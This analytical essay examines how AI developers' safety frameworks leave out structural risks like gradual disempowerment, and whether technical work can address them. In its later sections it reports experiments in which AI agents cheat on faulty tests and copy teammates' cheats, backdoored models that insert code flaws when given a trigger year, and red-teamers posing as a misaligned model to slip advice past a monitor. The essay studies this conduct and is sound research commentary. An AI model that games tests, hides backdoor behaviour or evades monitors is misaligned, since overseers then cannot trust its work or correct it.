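But measurability is the biggest obstacle, as it was for Shevlane and colleagues in 2023. This is a limit of the measuring method, so it supports the scope reading. Better measurement would not necessarily bring the risk back into scope, though, because OpenAI asks for tests of capabilities, and even an accurate survey of how officials use AI is not a capability test.

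OpenAI sometimes applies its other criteria loosely. It tracks self-improvement because this could cause a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose harmful consequences would be hard to predict. How this would lead to thousands of deaths is not much clearer than how gradual disempowerment would. However, a company can measure how much a model speeds up its own researchers much more easily than how much influence a society has lost.

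OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Its five entries include autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological capabilities, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on tests than it would in real use. None of them is about slow harm to society. One reason OpenAI puts a capability on this list is that it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, so the omission of structural risk is more telling than its failure to meet the criteria. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission.

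### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI did track one capability with an obvious bearing on society as a whole, the persuasiveness of its models. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised framework has persuasion on neither list. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

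OpenAI gives two kinds of reason for excluding persuasion from its framework. The first concerns the scope of that one policy. OpenAI writes that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. This reason would have been enough by itself. But OpenAI also makes a claim about the problem, writing that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", which is very close to what Dafoe said of structural risks.

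OpenAI's examples of such solutions are partly technical. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that develops a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from, and it supported state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI also says it still studies how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being. This empirical work is close to the problem of AI companions, which Google DeepMind's plan leaves out.

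Most of what OpenAI dropped concerned misuse rather than structural risk. But the persuasion tests were also the closest the framework came to measuring how far one assistant might shift a whole society's opinions without anyone intending it.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He had thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the framework's first version. His objection would apply equally to structural risk, because a problem that needs new laws may also need work from the company whose product contributes to it.

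OpenAI has since brought persuasion back under the name of harmful manipulation. It is one of four risk categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document published on 28 May 2026 to explain how OpenAI meets new legal requirements. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and, unlike for the other three categories, sets no graded tiers of risk. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but a slow harm may never produce a single incident. The document also calls all its risks "systemic", a term it takes from European law and does not use to mean structural risk.

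Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, as does Google DeepMind's safety policy. The category has become fairly common, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI both concentrate on deliberate campaigns.

OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, as *Path to Astra* explains. A few weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised changes to the framework concerning monitoring, alignment and security.

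### Anthropic's division of labour

Anthropic assigns societal effects to other parts of the company. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones Anthropic considers important, and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". This is the clearest scope limit in any of these documents because it tells readers where else in the company to look.

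Anthropic divides the work by how severe the harm is. It defines catastrophic risk as including existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems", with no minimum number of deaths. Humanity's gradual loss of control over its future would surely qualify, so it seems to belong in the scaling policy. But the policy's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

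The societal research may cover gradual disempowerment anyway. But when Anthropic describes its voluntary commitments, its examples of "societal impacts" are representation and discrimination. *Anthropic Expands Framework for Tackling AI Harms Across Key Risk Areas*, a news report on the company's wider approach to harm, mentions child safety, misinformation and fraud. Both halves of this arrangement could easily miss a slow catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't clearly leave the problem to governments either, since it prioritises biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research in the legal obligations it proposes for developers.

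Structural risk does enter the scaling policy in two places. One is the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic justifies partly by the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The safeguards it recommends at that threshold are meant to stop dangerous users, thieves, malicious insiders (including the company's own chief executive) and misaligned models. They are not meant to stop a government from using AI with the developer's permission to race ahead of its rivals, which might also upset the balance of power. Google DeepMind's policy has the same gap.

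The other is the race between developers, which determines how Anthropic organises the whole policy. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Anthropic describes a "collective action problem" in which, if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

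Anthropic's proposed response includes setting an example, solving technical problems and lobbying for regulation. Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development if necessary. Shah and colleagues excluded races between developers because their paper was about one company's approach. Anthropic's policy is also about one company's approach but still addresses competition, so the exclusion was a choice about what to cover and not a requirement of that kind of document.

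OpenAI has a smaller provision of this kind. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. It wants to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The rule would slow such a race, but standards could still fall a long way if every company stayed only a little more protective than the worst one.

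### Four ways to leave a risk out

These documents leave structural risks out in four ways, and each suggests something different about what the developer thinks.

| Form of exclusion | Example | Reading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Named and set aside with reasons | Shah and colleagues on structural risks | Either, depending on whether the reasons are about the document or the problem |
| Screened out by criteria | OpenAI on persuasion | Scope, unless readers take "we cannot measure it" to mean "it is not technical" |
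| Assigned to another team or document | Anthropic on concerns other than catastrophic risk | Scope, provided the other team really covers the risk |
| Never mentioned | Slow societal harm in OpenAI's Research Categories | Neither |

Persuasion belongs partly in the first row as well, since OpenAI named it and gave reasons.

Leaving structural risk out of a document is weak evidence that a developer dismisses it, because developers also leave out risks that are obviously technical. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report on its models leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. That omission is no reason to think Anthropic considers computer security a non-technical problem.

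Google DeepMind is unusual in naming structural risk as a main category, declaring it out of scope, and arguing that its parts are too varied for one plan. Other developers also concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and expect much of the answer to come from society. These common features are poor evidence of what Google DeepMind in particular believed, although several companies could share the same mistaken assumption.

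A developer that names a risk and declines to cover it generally tells the public more than one that omits it. Mowshowitz could answer OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion because OpenAI had published them. The Research Categories don't show whether OpenAI considered gradual disempowerment and rejected it, or never discussed it.

The case against naming an excluded risk is that people mistake it for a covered one. Clark and Axios both did this with the 2025 paper, which would not have misled them if it had listed only the two risks it covers. OpenAI's statement of principles invites the same mistake. It lists societal disruption among three types of failure, so a reader may assume that the Preparedness Framework has a category for it. Naming a risk also takes little effort, and candour can become an excuse. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judges it better to be honest about constraints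 than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but it raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change to justify weakening their own commitments.

These are good reasons to state an exclusion prominently, in the announcement as well as on a later page of the paper, but not to omit any mention of the risk. A reader who knows that a risk was excluded can at least ask who is addressing it.

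The precision of a developer's reasons may matter more than whether it names the risk. Anyone can test a harm against OpenAI's five criteria, even a harm OpenAI never mentions, and dispute the result. A critic has much less to test when the stated reason is that a risk "needs a bespoke approach." An exclusion would be more useful if the developer named the risk and stated what evidence would bring it back into the plan. For gradual disempowerment, that evidence might be a rise in the share of government decisions in which officials approve an AI's draft unchanged.

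## Whether structural risks are technical problems: arguments and experiments

A developer that dismisses structural risks as political might be right, and one that only meant to limit a paper's scope might still have left out problems that engineers can do nothing about. This section tests the claim behind the dismissal reading, that for all or nearly all structural risks, technical work could not supply a main part of the solution. Part of the answer follows from the 2025 paper's definition of structural risk.

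### Five firms

Suppose that a country has five insurers, and each hands its claims decisions to AI. If three or more do this, the country stops training enough human claims assessors to notice when the systems go wrong. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

If one insurer had kept its staff, the other four would still have automated, and the shortage would still have followed. Changing one firm's system would not have helped either. The harm is structural by the definition in the paper's extended abstract.

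Now suppose an engineer designs a version that sends a random tenth of claims to a human assessor first, so any firm using it has to keep assessors in practice. A firm with this version no longer adds to the shortage. If three firms adopt it, only two fully automated firms remain and the harm does not happen, so the design change has prevented a structural risk.

The definition rules out remedies that change only one system, but it still allows a remedy that changes three. If *n* firms automate and the harm needs *k* of them, a remedy has to reach *n* − *k* + 1 firms. For the insurers, that is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. The risk is structural whenever this number is two or more. If only three insurers had automated, any one of them could have prevented the shortage, so the risk would not have been structural. The number of firms involved seems an odd basis for deciding whether engineers should work on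 a problem.

Somebody still has to get three of the five insurers to adopt the design. Suppose the shortage would cost each insurer $10 million and the design costs each adopter $1 million. An insurer's own decision matters only if exactly two of the other four adopt, because with fewer the shortage happens anyway, and with more the others prevent it without its help. If the insurer thinks each rival has a 50 per cent chance of adopting, the chance of exactly two is 6 in 16, or 37.5 per cent. Adopting then saves it $3.75 million on average, well over the $1 million cost. If the design cost $5 million, the insurer would refuse, even though three adoptions would cost $15 million and save the five firms $50 million in total.

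The insurer's decision also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. If it gives each of them only a 10 per cent chance of adopting, the chance of exactly two adopting falls to about 5 per cent, and the average saving falls to about $0.5 million. Even the $1 million design then costs more than it saves on average. Technical work and coordination can partly substitute for each other here. An industry agreement or a law could change the insurer's expectations, but an engineer who got the cost down to $0.3 million would also solve the problem.

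Even a cheap remedy may need a law, though, if the shortage hurts policyholders and not insurers, because no insurer would gain by paying for the design. Three insurers could also agree to keep their staff and not automate at all, which would take no engineering. But they would lose all the savings they hoped for, so this agreement would be harder to reach and maintain.

The example also assumes that each insurer has its own system. If all five bought the same model from one developer, a single update could change the model for all of them. It is unclear whether the definition would count this as one system or five. If it counts as one, the harm is not structural, and the developer could prevent it alone, at least until customers who disliked the update moved to a rival. Leading developers sell the same model to thousands of businesses, so they may sometimes be able to do the coordinating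 that their customers can't.

The example of the five insurers shows that a structural risk can have a technical remedy. It does not show how many real risks are like this, and it assumes that everyone wants to avoid the shortage.

### When people disagree about the solution

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, 1973) contrasts "tame" problems, such as working out the structure of a chemical compound, with "wicked" ones, such as where to put a motorway or how to reduce crime. A chemist can tell when a tame problem is solved. People's descriptions of a wicked problem already depend on the solution they favour. Answers to it are better or worse, not true or false, and planners cannot do a harmless trial run, because every attempt changes people's lives.

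Several of the 2025 paper's examples, such as people losing their sense of achievement, fit this description, and Shah and colleagues allow that a solution may require political discussion. Engineers could design AI that leaves worthwhile tasks to humans, but they can't use engineering to settle whether people should want that.

Rittel and Webber's argument is not enough to support the dismissal reading. They were criticising the belief that professional planners could settle public policy questions scientifically. If wicked problems are beyond engineers for this reason, they are beyond government experts too. Rittel and Webber wanted the people affected to argue the problem out, rather than have one profession hand it to another. Engineers would still have work to do after that, such as designing a motorway once people have agreed on its route.

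Alignment also depends on the disputed ethical question of which goals AI should have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung separate this from the technical question of how to align AI with given goals. Few people would conclude from the dispute that alignment is not a technical problem. A researcher could likewise divide many structural risks into a technical question and an ethical one.

The division is not entirely clean, though. People often work out what they want by seeing what is possible, so a tool that engineers build in advance can settle the argument by default. If a company measured human influence by counting the decisions a person had signed, it would already have taken a side on what influence is. This is a good reason to involve more people in choosing the measure rather than to give up measuring.

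Some structural risks are not wicked problems. Hardly anyone wants trading agents to crash a market by accident, or two nuclear powers to start a war that neither intended. People may disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing these outcomes, but they know what would count as success.

### Where to draw the boundary

Selbst, boyd and three co-authors argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that computer scientists often define a system too narrowly. They called one version of this error the framing trap. A program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending might treat two groups equally, while judges follow the score for one group and override it for the other. The program would pass a fairness test, but the test would miss the unfairness in the court's decisions because the designers left the judges out of the system they tested.

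Calling a risk "not a technical problem" can involve the same error. If engineers consider only a model and its safeguards, the shortage of claims assessors looks like someone else's problem, but they have something to design once they include the assessors and the rule for sharing claims with them. Aircraft engineers took this wider view of collisions. The warning units on two approaching planes exchange signals so that one pilot gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. This works because regulators require airlines to carry compatible equipment.

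Selbst and colleagues' argument makes it harder to infer that a problem is not technical just because its causes lie outside the model. It gives equally little support to assuming that a better model is the answer, and they would not conclude that engineers should take over every social problem. Another error they identify, the solutionism trap, is to overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology.

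Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), comes closer to naming the technical work. Shah described it in 2021 as a technical paper about structural risks. Critch and Krueger sort research by whether one person or many delegate to one AI system or many. Most alignment research is about one person and one system. They ask what changes in the other cases, and what people would need in order to understand, instruct and control the systems they share.

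When a system serves many people, "do what the user wants" no longer has a clear meaning, so researchers have to work out how it should act if its owners disagree or know different things. They also need to predict how agents will treat one another when there are many systems, for example when each can read the other's code. Computer scientists and game theorists can study these questions with their ordinary methods.

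A research agenda shows only that people can ask technical questions about structural risk. The answers might turn out to be useless, and we can't settle by theorem whose instructions should count. Still, ARCHES makes it hard to argue that safety researchers would have nothing to work on.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave this risk its name. It argues that societies serve people now because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even people with little formal power some leverage. As AI replaces these people, those who run firms and states have less reason to look after them.

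Losses in one part of society add to those in another. People who are no longer needed at work have less money and bargaining power, and so less political influence. A state that no longer relies on its citizens' work can more easily ignore them, and it can also use AI to shape the culture in which they form their opinions. People then find it harder to organise and win back what they have lost. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

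They do not think aligning each AI system would prevent it. Suppose every AI does exactly what its owner asks. One cuts a company's wage bill, another helps a ministry decide cases faster, and a third makes films that hold people's attention. The owners are competing, and any who hold back to protect human influence fall behind. Better alignment might speed this up, because people hand more work to systems they trust.

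Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual systems "are not sufficient" and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Neither statement rules out technical work as a large part of an eventual plan. Their suggestions for slowing the process include both technical and institutional measures.

David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described some of the technical work in an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025. One project is an index of how much agency people are losing. Another trains language models only on text from before a given date, such as 1950, and checks how well they predict what happened next. If this works, similar models might help governments predict a policy's results. A third would let people own digital copies of their expertise so they can keep earning from it. Duvenaud said the research was at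 an early stage. Institutions could use the first two projects to learn what is happening or likely to happen, but the projects could not make them act.

### Would people see it coming?

Many readers of this argument reply that people would notice the danger and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the most developed version of this reply. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, job losses weaken people politically but do not provoke a movement that changes the law. He finds this unlikely given how often new technology has led to organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He adds that many workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

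Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, and he expects this to continue. If a few large countries kept people in charge, others might be able to copy them.

Jedlička's argument is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable. It is less reassuring than that suggests, because the Luddites lost, and he accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Regulatory differences could also make things worse if the countries that gave up human control fastest became the richest or the best armed.

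Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that the process would weaken the means of resistance as it unfolded. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have before world wars. He compared humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could watch the new industries grow, yet mostly missed out on the wealth.

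Wiblin pointed out a tension in this, since people without jobs would have more time than ever to protest, and AI to help them. Duvenaud agreed and said this was why governments would crack down, since they would no longer need those people to work. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If citizens end up disempowered whether they are passive or rebel, it is unclear what evidence from the next few years could count against it.

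Two other papers clarify the disagreement. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that every decision made without people leaves institutions less able to exercise judgement. People would keep their votes and formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge AI's decisions. On this view, foresight helps only if it comes early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions without losing power, because they can take back control. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

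Engineers can work on the condition about restoring influence. A ministry could test whether its staff can still run a benefits office for a week without AI, much as hospitals test their backup generators. The insurers' design serves the same purpose by keeping human assessors in practice. A developer could design its products to make such tests easier, but only the ministry can decide to run one.

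Much of the dispute is about whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets better advice. Loyal and capable AI advisers might help rival firms or governments reach agreements and check that the others are keeping them. If so, ordinary alignment research would considerably reduce structural risk. But the same advisers might be just as good at finding loopholes and making threats. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, but researchers can at least study small groups of AI agents.

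### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that did this with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

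Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Ninety-four per cent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out.

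In larger experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the latest code of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". Cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

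The results are a problem for any plan that tests models one at a time. An evaluator who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have found that it seldom cheats, but it cheated almost every time once it saw a teammate get away with cheating.

Whether this counts as structural again depends on how one counts systems. In the team experiments, many agents cheated independently in the first round, so changing one would have left plenty of others to imitate, which fits the definition. But the agents were copies of one model, and a developer could change them all by retraining it. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A team of only such agents might never have had the problem.

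That result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. So developers can't assume that a model that behaves well in one kind of team will behave well in another.

Vaid also tried several ways of stopping the spread without retraining anything:

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
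|---|---|---|
| A line in the file stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| The same note (gpt-5.6-luna) | 95% | 81% |
| One warning from an honest agent in the team chat, with no labels in the file | 61 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Two such warnings | 61 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Warnings from honest agents in the networks of 256, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

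The timing of warnings made a large difference. After a warning in the chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the file had already labelled as accepted. Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and warning the team before the label is applied.

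These remedies are all technical, and they work by changing the file, the labels or the chat that the agents share, not by fixing a single agent. This is good evidence that engineers can reduce at least one harm that arises when agents interact.

Vaid's experiments are much weaker evidence about an economy. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Vaid also controlled everything the agents could see. If the agents belonged to rival companies, no one would automatically have the right to edit the shared file, decide which tests to hide or make every company pass on warnings. Some companies might also prefer work that passes quickly. Vaid mentions a 2026 case study by Paglieri, Tomašev and others in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. People can be in the same position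 when there is nobody with authority they can report to.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Vaid studied how AI agents influence one another. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects people, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

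They count someone as disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. An AI model rated each relevant conversation on a scale from none to severe. When they compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent differed by at most one step.

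Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports the potential for severely distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and actions in 1 in 6,000. In the belief cases, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was plotting against them, and in the action cases, users let Claude make many of their decisions. Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

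About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 that involved it.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, that the user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. One common complaint was "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret following an assistant's advice don't always return to say so.

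This is close to Mowshowitz's case of the person who defers to an AI until they can no longer run their own life. Sharma and colleagues make clear that they did not measure gradual disempowerment. Privacy rules limited them to single conversations, and they leave structural forms of disempowerment to future work. They also note that humanity could lose influence over its institutions whether or not many individuals become disempowered in their sense. The rates they found were low, but such rates are weak evidence about the structural risk whether they are low or high.

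Structural harm might not show up in any single conversation. If an assistant gave millions of people the same sensible advice about how to vote or raise children, a classifier could rate every conversation as harmless while a society's opinions grew more alike. Detecting that would require comparing answers across users and over time, and the company that runs the assistant is in the best position to do this because it has the data. But there is no obvious reason to let the company decide how much similarity is too much.

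The study did find one way the harm could grow. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers have long used such ratings to train their models, so they could unintentionally reward the behaviour. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

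They also tested a preference model, which scores answers roughly as people would and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its choices neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test is rough because the prompts were artificial and the grader was inconsistent, but it suggests a technical fix in which preference models are trained to count a user's independence as part of a good answer.

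Anthropic thinks changes to the model are unlikely to be enough, because users often ask for help that replaces their own judgement and accept it without much resistance. It wants to teach people to recognise when they are giving up that judgement. A company that withholds such help may also lose users to rivals, which puts the company in much the same position as an insurer deciding whether to pay for the safer design.

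The ratings give some reason to think the conflict is smaller than this. When users showed signs of having acted against their own values, their ratings fell well below average. A company that asked for ratings a month after a conversation, instead of immediately, might find that its customers mind the restraint less than it feared. Asking later would not help people whose beliefs the assistant had distorted, because those who came to believe something false and acted on it still rated their conversations highly.

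## What each reading commits a developer to

A developer that leaves structural risk out of a paper for reasons of scope implies that the work still needs doing, while one that leaves it out as a non-technical problem implies that somebody else has to do it. Either position has consequences for how the developer should behave afterwards. Shah and colleagues state a few of these, and the rest are inferences from the two readings.

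| Reading | Commitment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Say who will address structural risk | Inference |
| Scope | Return to it | Partly stated: Shah and colleagues leave approaches to "future work" |
| Scope | Don't present the paper as a complete safety plan | Stated: technical work is "only half of the picture" |
| Scope | List the risk as unaddressed in any overall claim of safety | Inference |
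| Dismissal | Defend the claim that the problems are not technical | Inference |
| Dismissal | Accept that governments and others must act | Partly stated: the risks "often require new norms or institutions" |
| Dismissal | Don't oppose their action merely because it comes from outside | Inference |
| Dismissal | Give them the information they need | Inference |

### If the exclusion is a limit on scope

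The more a developer's document claims to cover, the more firmly the developer should say who will address a risk it leaves out. Shevlane and colleagues wrote about one tool, model evaluation, so nobody would have expected them to say who should do all the other work in AI safety. The 2025 paper sets out "Google DeepMind's approach to mitigating severe risks from AGI", so a reader would look there first for the company's plan on gradual disempowerment. Since the plan is not there, the paper should at least indicate where to look next.

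A single sentence naming the responsible team would be enough, provided the team knows about the job and has the means to do it. If a developer left dependence on AI to academics, for example, they could do little about it unless the developer also gave them data on how people use its products.

The commitment to return to the risk is harder to specify, because "future work" has no date. New evidence about AI capabilities would bring a deferred risk back into the plan but not structural risk, so a developer would need to set a fixed date for returning to it. California already requires large developers to review their safety policies at least once a year, and a developer could add structural risk to that review. It wouldn't have to produce a plan each time. A note that the team had looked again and still had no good approach would be enough to keep the commitment and show outsiders that the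 work was unfinished.

Shah and colleagues mostly avoid presenting their paper as a complete safety plan, but the company's announcement did not mention that the paper excludes structural risk. The commitment not to present the paper as complete therefore applies to whoever writes the press material as much as to the researchers.

Mowshowitz comes close to stating the last commitment when he praises Google for being clear about the risks that the paper defers: "If you're going to defer, be clear about that." The same reasoning suggests that a developer should still be clear about the deferral later, when it tells customers or regulators that a product is safe.

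### If the exclusion is a claim about the problem

A developer that thinks structural risks are not technical problems has made a sweeping claim and should be able to defend it. It could test the claim with a stress test, a method Shah and colleagues use for alignment, in which researchers find an assumption that a safety argument depends on and try hard to produce a counterexample.

One of their case studies concerns the assumption that standard training can remove bad behaviour from a model. Hubinger and colleagues built models that inserted security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then trained the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the models kept inserting the flaws.

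A developer could test the dismissal reading in the same way by asking a capable team to look for structural risks that technical work could largely solve. The team could start with the insurers and the cheating agents from the previous section. A dozen good examples would refute the claim, but one would not, because the claim allows for a few exceptions. If the team searched hard and found none, that would be some evidence for the claim.

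Accepting that governments must act commits a developer to more than calling governance important. If it believes a danger is serious and its own engineers cannot do much about it, it should want somebody else to start working on it soon. That might be a legislature, or even a medical regulator or a teachers' union.

The developer can still object to a bad law. Shah and colleagues warn that premature regulation can often backfire, and point to the deregulation of airlines, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. The developer could reasonably argue this way against a particular bill, but it could not consistently argue that lawmakers should leave structural risk to the companies, because it has already said that the companies can't solve it.

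Governments would also need information that only the developer has. To find out whether hospitals could still work without AI, a health ministry would have to know how many hospitals use it, for which decisions, and how often staff overrule it. The developer could supply totals without revealing anything about individual patients. Shah and colleagues argue for demonstrating misalignment to government leaders because this creates "a common knowledge base of AI risk" on which people can build coordinated solutions, and their reasoning applies equally well to dependence on AI.

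Under the dismissal reading, a developer's safety researchers therefore have fewer commitments than under the scope reading, but its policy staff have more. A company could avoid both sets of commitments by telling regulators that its researchers will get to the problem, while its researchers assume regulators are handling it. Outsiders can guard against this by asking the company which group it expects to address the problem.

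### Harms that no company can prevent alone

A company might answer that it owes none of this. People usually think nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and by definition no single party can prevent a structural harm by changing its own behaviour. If one developer held back, its customers would go to a rival and the harm would happen anyway. Many ordinary businesses are in the same position. For example, a car maker contributes to traffic jams, but hardly anyone expects it to publish a plan for ending them. Mowshowitz's defence of Google's exclusion is a mild version of this view.

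The argument works against a duty to prevent the harm, but it is much weaker against the commitments in the table. A company can carry out every one of them without its rivals' cooperation, whether that means naming a team, publishing its reasons or giving a ministry some figures.

The objection would also excuse too much, because contributing to a harm can create duties that fall short of preventing it. Suppose that fifty factories discharge waste into a river, and that the fish would die even if any one of them stopped. The objection implies that no factory had any duty and that nobody was at fault. Most people would say that each factory should at least measure what it discharges, tell the others and the authorities, and support a reasonable limit.

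This reply is a moral inference that the 2025 paper does not make, but lawmakers have used a related idea. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, a risk counts if a developer's model would "materially contribute" to certain disasters, even if it is not the only cause. The legislators added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", according to the copy of the act in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They were writing about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the wording supports the principle but does not apply it to structural risk.

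The objection is partly right. A company's duties should depend on how much it contributes to the risk, and a start-up with a few thousand users owes a health ministry much less than the maker of an assistant that half the country's hospitals use. If naming structural risk creates obligations, companies may also be punished for candour, and a cautious lawyer will advise them not to mention it.

A developer that has never mentioned structural risk has no exclusion to explain or defend. But it would still be obliged to share information with a ministry, because its product contributes to the problem whatever it has published.

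### A safety case for an assistant used in hospitals

The difference between the readings matters most when a developer claims that a product is safe. Shah and colleagues want developers to support such claims with safety cases. They use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, in which a safety case is an argument that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

Suppose 600 hospitals use the same AI assistant to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The developer's testers spend months trying and failing to get the assistant's help with weapons or cyberattacks. Other testers play the part of a misaligned model and also fail to slip harmful advice past the system that monitors the assistant. The developer writes up these results as a safety case.

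Over the next three years the assistant gives good advice, and the hospitals stop training nurses to do the same job. At 400 of the hospitals, nobody on the staff can now do that job well. No one has misused the assistant, and it has done what its developer intended. This loss of skill fits the longer definition of structural risk in the 2025 paper because it was unintended and built up slowly.

On either reading, the document supports the conclusions that the assistant is unlikely to cause severe harm through misuse and that the developer would probably catch harmful advice. It doesn't show that the assistant is safe for the country's hospitals, because none of its tests covered what would happen to the hospitals without the assistant.

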